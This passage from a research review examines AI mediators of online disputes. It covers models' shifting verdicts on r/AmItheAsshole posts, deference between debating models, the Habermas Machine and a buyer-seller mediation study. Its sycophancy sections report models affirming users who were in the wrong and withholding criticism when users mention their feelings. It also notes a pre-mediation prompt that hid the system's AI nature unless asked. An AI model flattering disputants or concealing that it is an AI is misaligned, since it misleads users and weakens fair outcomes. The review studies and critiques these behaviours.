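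Local rules don't settle what is fair either. Ye and colleagues found that moderators of r/halo, a forum about a video game series, had removed an inoffensive comment expressing disappointment with a Halo console. The researchers thought the comment's criticism of the product might explain the removal. A mediator that had learned that community's norms faithfully could treat an unhappy customer as the problem. Cho and colleagues haven't yet built a mediator on their framework, so nobody knows how one would handle a community whose rules are unfair.

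## Asking models who is in the wrong: verdicts on everyday conflicts

The flame-war study scored models' judgments against principles that other models had drafted. Another part of Reddit, r/AmItheAsshole, supplies verdicts from people. Users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly, and commenters reply with one of five labels. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the poster, while NTA ("not the asshole") clears the poster and usually blames the other side. ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everybody, NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody, and INFO asks for more information before judging.

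Researchers use the forum because its quarrels are real and untidy but still come with countable labels. They can also pick posts written after a model's training data ends, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. The disputes, such as who keeps a gaming chair after a break-up, are the kind an AI mediator would handle. Most of these tests cover only judgment, because the model has to assign blame but not calm anyone.

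### Telling the same story differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether four models would keep their verdicts on 2,939 posts from early 2025 when the same conflict was told differently. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three rewrites made trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, either by removing the forum's slang from a first-person account or by turning the narrator into "the main person". The other six added persuasive language, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all preserved the core conflict.

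They also varied the way they asked. Normally the model gave a verdict and then explained it. In the variations, it explained first, received the same instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or received only the post, with no instructions. In that last case, another model inferred the verdict from the free-form reply.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
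|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same post, asked three times) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial wording | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive touch | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
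| No instructions | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

The percentages are the share of verdicts that changed. Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did, but a new point of view changed about a quarter of them, and the third-person version changed more than the other new point of view. This is a problem for mediation software, which may well summarize a thread in the third person ("User A posted a guide and User B objected") before judging it.

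Persuasion didn't always work in the narrator's favour. In one post, a man had seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, and he tried to nudge her out of it when she asked for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-justification raised the rate of blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3. The second effect may be reasonable, since friends' opinions are some evidence about a person's conduct. But it means that a disputant who reports the criticism is more likely to be blamed than one who leaves it out.

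Removing the instructions had the largest effect. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2% when they replied freely, mostly with support and practical advice. If a company tests its mediator by demanding verdicts and then deploys it as a friendly chat partner, users will get rather different behaviour from what the company tested.

The 55% figure probably overstates how much more the prompt matters than the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the prompt tests on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, most verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. About 9% of them flipped when the story changed, compared with about half of the verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. Free-form replies are also hard to classify. Two people who labeled them chose the same label 66% of the time,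 though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply implicated the narrator. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold drop in blame.

Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. They tended to re-check their reasoning on the posts where verdicts were least consistent, which suggests that those posts were hard to judge. Verdicts that varied when the question was repeated were also the most likely to change after a rewrite, so repeating the question helps to identify such posts. A developer could have the mediator judge a quarrel several times and, if the answers differ, ask the parties a question rather than imply a view.

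### Models that debate the verdict

Another possible remedy for a single model's unstable verdicts is a panel of models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement among commenters, drawn from the same months. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's verdict and explanation, and answered again until they agreed or had completed four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model had read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

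When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28% of debates with GPT-4.1 and 34% of those with Gemini. Gemini changed its verdict in 33% of debates with Claude and 41% of those with GPT-4.1.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement within one round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. That is oddly lower than the 66% of posts on which the two agreed without seeing each other's answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate each model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow the others. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that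 verdict rose about ninefold. Gemini's rose about fivefold, and Claude's barely changed.

The models also differed before any debate. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 79% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the other two to empathy and constructive dialogue. In the quarrel over the copied railway stations, that is roughly the difference between pressing Tom to say where his files came from and asking Leila to be kinder about it. The standard of fairness a panel applies could therefore depend on which model speaks first. In one three-way ordering, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended by clearing the poster, but that effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

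Suppose a forum has one model judge Leila and Tom's quarrel and a second model review the verdict. If the reviewer behaves like GPT-4.1 and has read the first verdict, its agreement is very weak evidence that the verdict is right. The forum would learn more by having both models judge the quarrel without seeing each other's answers and showing a moderator any disagreement. Instructing the models to seek consensus is no substitute for this. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave consensus the same weight as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often.

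The researchers ran each debate only once and acknowledge that newer models have replaced these three, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest. The order effect is worth testing again in any system that uses several models.

### Hearing one side at a time

Mediators often see the parties separately, as the two mediators in the carpet-cleaning case did. An AI mediator that messages Leila and Tom privately would hear each of them tell their own side, much as readers of r/AmItheAsshole hear the poster's. A sycophantic one might tell Leila that anybody would be furious and tell Tom that he has been remarkably patient, and both would return to the thread surer that they were right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models given a conflict framed from opposing sides endorsed both sides in nearly half of cases.

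Sycophancy about facts is fairly easy to measure. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to a question and checked whether the model abandoned the right answer. A quarrel has no established right answer, so researchers need a substitute, and their choice affects what they can conclude.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Because the forum had blamed every poster, any disagreement with it counted as leniency, and a model that made random mistakes would also have looked sycophantic. A separate comparison on general requests for advice doesn't have this problem, and it found that the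 models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than human advisers did.

The same researchers then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, those who spoke to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma. The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who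 had received the affirming one.

Two of these findings matter particularly for mediators. The affirming replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, although a large part of mediation is getting each side to consider the other's. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on them, so labelling an AI mediator's messages may satisfy a disclosure rule without making them less persuasive.

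The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the harm done by flattery from the effect of being told off. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was in the wrong, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. A mediator that pushed such people to make amends would repeat the mistake Grillo saw in divorce mediation.

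Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, instead compared each model's responses to the same post presented in two ways. They gave seven models 200 posts from the forum, first asking for comments on "the narrator's actions", as if the narrator were somebody else, and then sending each post as the user's own message. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. One model's comments on the narrator called this highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. Its reply to the juror said the experience must have been surprising and intense, and only mildly noted that jurors should be impartial.

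When they addressed the author, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgments they had made about the narrator, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. Sycophancy may not explain the whole gap. The version about the narrator asked for an evaluation, while the direct version contained only the post, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing the instructions is enough to sharply reduce blame. A cleaner test would ask for an evaluation both times and change only whose story it was.

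The results on emotion avoid this difficulty because they compare direct replies with other direct replies. Li, Menon and colleagues added a note to the system prompt about how the user had recently been feeling. A note about loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and one about distress raised it by 10.3. Even a note about joy raised it by 7.8, so any mention of feelings seems to soften the reply somewhat. The increases were largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points. The notes had little effect on Claude, but its share of withheld criticism rose by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

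The models' hesitation is understandable, since a decent friend might also wait before telling a lonely person that they had behaved badly, but a mediator has to consider the other person too. If Tom writes that he has had an awful month and Leila writes only about the files, a mediator that goes easy on Tom as a result has let his mood influence how it treats her complaint. It could be gentle with him and still ask where the files came from. Li, Menon and colleagues similarly suggest that developers train a model's empathic tone separately from its evaluation.

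### Preparing room-mates to negotiate

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI system for *pre-mediation*, the preparatory talk a mediator has with each party separately before they meet. Thirty-eight students imagined they were about to negotiate with two room-mates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI and eighteen with professional human mediators, for eight to ten minutes each.

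The system used several copies of GPT-4o. One inferred the student's preferences, one conducted the conversation, one approved or rejected each message before it was sent, and one wrote a report for the human mediator who would handle the joint session. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI also estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

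Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment and the fall as flexibility.

The result fits Cheng and colleagues' findings, but it is weak evidence by itself. The groups were small, and Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the difference in importance ratings. A higher rating is also not necessarily bad, since a student who realises during preparation that she can't study without quiet hours has learned something useful for the negotiation. A student whose rating falls may have found a compromise, or may have been talked out of caring.

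In a second study with 22 new students, the researchers told the model to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also made the critic stricter. In the first study it had rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each compliment looked harmless on its own. In the second, it intervened in 22.2%. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate, which shows that sycophantic wording, at least, is easy to reduce. The paper doesn't report importance ratings for the second study, so it is unknown whether the students also became more flexible. The rise in trust was no longer statistically significant, so a company that chose its mediator by user ratings might well prefer the flattering version.

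The prompt also told the model to introduce itself as the participant's mediator and to disclose that it was an AI only if asked. This would be hard to defend under the hidden-influence account of manipulation if the product were for real disputants, who might confide in the mediator thinking it was a person.

### Whose norms decide who was wrong?

When a model and the forum agree that someone behaved badly, both may be applying the norms of the same few countries. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites an estimate that 48% of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect American norms.

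Li, Kang and De Bie compared models' verdicts in English and Chinese on 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese set, with each collection translated into the other language. All thirteen models were more lenient than the human baseline on the Chinese dilemmas, and twelve were on the Reddit posts. On average, the models blamed the narrator in 39.6% of the Reddit posts, compared with 53.6% for the forum, and in 29.7% of the Chinese dilemmas, compared with a human baseline of 50%. Most models became even more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

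To find out why, the researchers mixed the languages for nine of the models, for example by giving a model an English story and telling it to reason in Chinese. On the Reddit posts, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the rate of blame by about 7.2 percentage points, twice as much as changing the language of the story. The models kept their moral priorities in nearly the same order but applied them less severely in Chinese, much as bilingual people tend to judge more leniently when they reason in a foreign language.

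Li, Kang and De Bie rightly don't call this a cultural difference. With only two languages, they can't tell whether the effect is specific to Chinese or would appear with any language other than English. Either way, if Leila complains in English and Tom in Chinese, and the mediator reasons in the language of whoever wrote to it, they may receive different verdicts on the same files without either of them knowing.

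*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) covers more countries but doesn't cover judgements of fault. It uses a survey in which over 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh, flirt or read a newspaper in various situations. It compares each society's average ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Asking in the local language helped only modestly.

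When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers that most closely matched their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest match. But the answers were not especially close to what Americans had told the survey. By that measure, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The models' default is therefore nearer to an inaccurate picture of American norms than to the norms themselves, and an American disputant might also find it strange.

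None of this directly shows that models' verdicts about who is at fault follow some countries' norms more than others'. To test that, researchers would need to have people in many countries judge the same quarrels, then check whose verdicts the models matched. The survey results do suggest that naming a disputant's country in the prompt is a poor remedy, because the model may lack information about how norms there differ.

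### From a verdict to a mediation

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole are self-selected, and their majority can be wrong. Any claim that models are too lenient because they blame fewer people than Reddit does assumes that Reddit blames the right number. The best evidence against using these models as judges is that they give inconsistent verdicts on the same conflict, which is a problem whether or not the crowd is right. If a model changes its verdict because the narrator is now called "the main person", or because a different model spoke first, at least one of its answers is unjustified.

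Nobody in these studies showed human judges the original and rewritten posts to see how often their verdicts changed, and the research on bilingual people suggests that human verdicts can also shift for irrelevant reasons. Where reasonable people disagree, as they did over all 1,000 posts in the debate study, some inconsistency in a model's verdicts may be appropriate, but it becomes a problem when the mediator presents one of its possible answers as a settled view.

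The stories are also one-sided. On a public thread, a mediator reads what both people wrote and can see, for instance, that Tom never answered Leila's question. No single narrator controls the facts, so the audits may exaggerate how easily one person could win the mediator over. The audits are more relevant to private messages, or to a system that starts work when one party files a complaint. There the model, like the forum's readers, has only one side's account and can't check it.

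A mediator doesn't have to give a verdict. Of the forum's five labels, INFO (more information needed) is the closest to what a good facilitative mediator does after hearing one side, but the audits mostly asked models to choose whom to blame. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions, 21% of replies reached no verdict, compared with 2% or fewer in the two other prompt variations. It would be useful to know how many of those replies asked the question that would have settled the matter and how many just avoided a judgment.

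A test closer to mediation would start with disputes where both people have written accounts. Researchers could give a model the two accounts in both orders, and write to it as each party in turn. They would check whether its description of the facts stayed the same and whether its questions were equally hard for both people. They could also separately ask the disputants whether the model's replies reflected what they were angry about.

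## The Habermas Machine: fairness as what all sides will endorse

The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, counts a statement as good if the people who disagree will endorse it. The flame-war study, by contrast, took its standard of fairness from other models, and r/AmItheAsshole takes its verdicts from strangers. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who on their reading held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They built it for political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants each write privately to the machine and never talk to each other. The machine writes back to the group, much as a human mediator might go back and forth between separate rooms.

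### From private opinions to a group statement

A group typically has five people, who each spend five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model drafts sixteen candidate group statements based on all the opinions. The model is a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, which the researchers trained further on statements earlier participants had rated highly.

A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the sixteen candidates. It reads that person's opinion alongside a candidate and produces a score, r, for how strongly the person is likely to agree. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs, so that the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

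P(person prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

If X scores one point higher than Y, the predicted chance that the person prefers X is about 73%. The machine turns each person's scores into a ranking and counts the rankings as equally weighted ballots in a simulated election.

In the experiments, the machine repeated this process to produce several statements, and the participants then ranked them themselves. Each person wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine drafted revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group voted again. Finally, participants chose between the original winner and the revised one. A round took about fifteen minutes. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the statements.

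Both the simulated and the real elections used the *Schulze method*, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose the electric bicycle forum wants a policy on guides like Marek's, and a third member, Dana, joins him and Ines. The machine has three candidate statements:

- **Allow:** members may post any battery guide, and readers decide for themselves.
- **Warn:** a guide may stay up if it opens with a fire warning and explains how the author tested the cells.
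- **Remove:** the forum takes down guides to packs made from mixed second-hand cells.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Remove | Warn | Allow |
| Marek | Allow | Warn | Remove |
| Dana | Warn | Allow | Remove |

Counting only first choices gives a three-way tie. In head-to-head comparisons, Warn beats Allow two to one, because Ines and Dana prefer it, and beats Remove two to one, because Marek and Dana prefer it. A statement that beats every rival wins, so the group gets Warn.

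Now suppose Dana prefers Allow to Warn. Allow then beats both rivals by two to one and wins, even though Ines ranks it last and Warn is nobody's last choice. The rule is based on majority preferences, so it doesn't guarantee a statement that all sides will endorse. The drafting model would probably produce few candidates as one-sided as Allow, and Ines could criticise the winner before the second vote, but the other two could still outvote her.

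In some elections, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. The method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

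### What the UK experiments found

The researchers ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Much stronger models now exist, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the procedure.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (about 126 words compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. But the mediators were amateurs and this experiment had no critique round, so it doesn't show how the machine compares with a professional who can revise a draft.

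The paper's summary reports that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the 155 judges found the statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less like the writer's personal opinion. But their ratings showed no statistically detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two measures closest to what a disputant would mean by fairness.

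The critiques helped. In three main experiments with 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they put more work into, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. The groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

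Opinions also converged, with group agreement rising by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Even so, people reported in 60% of rounds that their view had stayed the same.

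In a control experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups' views did not converge. These participants couldn't answer one another, although Tessler and colleagues' summary describes them as directly exchanging views. The control therefore shows that group statements do more than exposure to other opinions, but not that they do more than a conversation would. Views also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does.

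### Dissenters get more of the text but lose supporters

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used another model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so the text had moved towards the minority's position.

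Participants, however, more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds with an initial disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A revised statement can therefore give dissenters more space and still leave fewer of them. Those who switched sides may have heard a good argument or felt outnumbered, and measuring the text can't show which. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no relationship.

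They also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the statements had caused the shifts. But they measured only how far a text leaned towards one side, which would miss a well-chosen example or an omitted objection. The assembly had no expert testimony, so participants had no outside check on each other's claims.

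### Objections to agreement as the goal

Endorsement has an advantage over the standards in the earlier cases. The members of r/atheism can read a statement and reject it, so nobody at a company has to decide what fairness means there. This is close to the principle of self-determination in human mediation.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI could help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and the idea of rationality behind it. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), summarises Volpe's central argument as a conflict between optimising for consensus and communicative autonomy, roughly people's ability to work out their views by exchanging reasons. Suppose two groups endorse the same statement about asylum, one after an evening of argument and the other after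 fifteen minutes of ranking drafts. Both groups could give it the same endorsement scores, but on Volpe's view only the first has clearly deliberated.

The Habermas Machine's statements contain reasons, which participants can answer in their critiques, and few forum disputes involve careful argument anyway. But participants are answering a text that nobody in the group wrote, and they never have to face the person who disagrees with them.

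In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues more strongly that a process without argument between participants isn't deliberative. People intervene four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and the machine does everything else. Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but called consensus "unattainable".

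Palomo Hernández also finds value choices throughout the design. The researchers wrote seed questions, used a model to generate topics from them, and then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. One seed question asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which can imply that they have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could bring its own questions, so this objection applies to the experiments more than to the machine. The choice of training data is harder to separate from the machine, because its ranking model learned the preferences of a particular set of participants and may predict other people's less well.

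The Habermas Machine counts rankings, which record the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Palomo Hernández calls its idea of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but that rule belonged to a 2022 predecessor. The broader point still holds, because the choice of rule can decide the winner. In the second version of the battery vote, suppose all three members rate Warn 5 out of 7, while Ines rates Allow 1 and the other two rate it 6. The Schulze method picks Allow. Adding up the ratings picks Warn, by 15 to 13, and so does a rule that considers only the least satisfied person. More data about the three members would not show which rule is fair.

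Palomo Hernández also claims that the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement, which seems too strong. Tessler and colleagues write that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Their Brexit discussions did not change opinion, and they reported this as an ordinary result.

### Agreeable vagueness

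Rewarding endorsement could also favour statements that require little of anyone. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, cautions in its scoring rubric that "the wage should be fair" may win wide support but score low on quality. Suppose the battery vote included the statement "Our members value both safety and the freedom to experiment." Marek would probably prefer it to Warn because it doesn't require him to do anything, while Ines would prefer Warn. Dana, who has the least at stake, would have the deciding vote and might well choose the new statement because it sounds more pleasant.

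The UK results are somewhat reassuring because outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones. Tessler and colleagues also trained both of the machine's models partly on quality ratings, which participants gave regardless of whether they agreed. But the human mediators earned their bonuses by being preferred, so they had the same incentive to please. The experiment didn't include a mediator whose reward depended on stating precisely where the group disagreed.

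In Klenk's account, a manipulator doesn't care whether a method reveals reasons to people. A machine that chose wording purely for predicted approval would be open to the charge of manipulation. Training on quality and inviting critiques both weaken that charge, though an operator could drop either to save time or money.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) also gives operators a reason not to replace the real vote with the simulated one. Shao used language models to replay the discussions of 100 human groups about a logic puzzle, starting one model from each person's initial answer. In the two comparisons that best corrected for differences in how people and models took part, the models reached full consensus about 34 or 44 percentage points more often than the people, depending on the mode. The models' consensus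 also didn't indicate whether the group had the right answer. The Habermas Machine's ranking model works differently and learned from real votes, but it too can predict agreement that people wouldn't give.

### The developers' reply

The developers address many of these objections in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The paper names neither critic, and an August 2025 version predates both critiques, so it isn't a direct rebuttal.

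Tessler and colleagues largely agree that the design contains value choices, and argue that this can be an advantage. Because the machine has a separate counting rule, its operators can disclose it and could change it to give minorities more weight. A chatbot that just writes a compromise has no such rule to inspect. The researchers prefer rankings to ratings partly because people can exaggerate a rating to gain influence.

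They also discuss fairness in the two earlier steps. The drafting model has no special mechanism to make its candidate statements represent the group's range of views, so a person might not support any of them. The ranking model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If it misreads Ines's opinion, the machine will cast the wrong vote for her. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, which would also help people see whose preferences the chosen statement is predicted to satisfy.

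The developers define common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This is a good answer to the objection that the machine must end every dispute. Other tools already show disagreement in a similar way. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on each other's comments and shows where the groups differ.

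But the 2024 experiments didn't test whether describing where a group disagrees would serve it better than a shared position. A voting rule might not select that description even when it is the more accurate statement, because people like Ines and Marek could both prefer the sentence about safety and freedom to a blunt account of what divides them.

The developers expect the risk of vagueness to grow with the size of the group, and write that optimising for endorsement among thousands of people might produce "short, bland statements". They propose working in stages, so that 1,000 residents would start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, though a view held by one person at each table might disappear at the first stage. Summarising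 everyone at once may also underrepresent minorities. When models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs or on how AI changes life, every model represented the opinions of self-identified minorities less well than those of other people.

Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge individual clauses. In one invented example, 12 of the 200 people in a transport debate want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 flags the phrase and chooses a more specific wording. Each draft would also have to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Zaghouani presents this as a design for others to test, so its effect on endorsement is unknown.

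Some people may not want a machine in this role, however good its statements are. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The UK experiments could measure endorsement only among people who had agreed to take part.

### When two people quarrel and one is wrong

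With only two voters, the election hardly works, because one statement can beat another only if both people prefer it. If Dana leaves the battery vote, the remaining voters, Ines and Marek, have exactly opposite rankings, so every pair of statements ties one to one, including Warn against each of the extremes. The operator would need another way to choose a statement, and that method would determine how much weight a compromise gets.

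A more serious problem is that if both people must endorse the statement, either of them can keep a fact out of it. If Tom copied Leila's railway stations, he is unlikely to endorse a statement that says so. They might both accept that creators deserve respect, but that leaves out her complaint. A group statement on the voting age can sensibly fall between the members' opinions, as 96% of the statements in the UK experiments did. But Tom either copied the files or he didn't, and a statement halfway between their accounts could be unfair to whichever of them is telling the truth.

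The machine can't find out. The 2024 paper says the machine can't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. The machine also relies on people to report their views sincerely, which Tom has an obvious reason not to do.

The UK participants also discussed public policy questions that the researchers had screened to avoid offensive exchanges. They had no insults to forgive and nothing to return. In a later paper, the developers acknowledge that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which private messages to a machine do little to build. If Leila wants an apology, a group statement that Tom ranked first is a poor substitute. When a dispute affects other people, as the one over the battery guide does, an outcome isn't fair just because both disputants endorse it.

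Parts of the procedure would still be better than having a model post straight into a thread. Leila and Tom could each give their account privately, then criticise a draft before anyone else saw it. Their endorsement is also the right test for terms that are theirs to settle, such as whether a credit and a withdrawn insult would end the dispute.

The mediator could use the developers' map of disagreement to set out the facts: "Both packs contain a sign that says 'Plaform 2', and Leila posted hers in March. Leila and Tom disagree about whether he copied it." Tom can accept this without admitting that he copied anything. If he refuses to endorse even the first sentence, which anyone can check by opening the files, the operator has to decide whether the mediator may post it without his agreement.

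## AI mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers

Buyers and sellers can usually settle a dispute by giving something back, such as a refund from the seller or the removal of the buyer's bad review, whereas the people who tried the Habermas Machine had nothing to return to each other. Researchers can therefore test whether an AI mediator helps buyers and sellers settle, and on what terms. For *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, published in September 2026, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch had people argue over a purchase in a live chat that had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator.

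### A staged quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) worked with an expert in dispute resolution to design the quarrel in *KODIS* so that it would make people angry. A buyer orders what looks like a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and receives a generic one. The seller believes the listing never mentioned Bryant and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two sides read different versions of events, so they argue about the facts as well as the money. They can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologises.

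Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) found in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* that 19% of 2,025 such disputes between people ended without an agreement. The rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least. This is some reason to think that calming people would help them settle, but participants reported their frustration afterwards, so some of it may have come from failing to agree.

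In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 Americans recruited online played the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, partly because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need a mediator. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were also recruited online and had no professional training. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers earned a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal and nothing extra if the talks failed.

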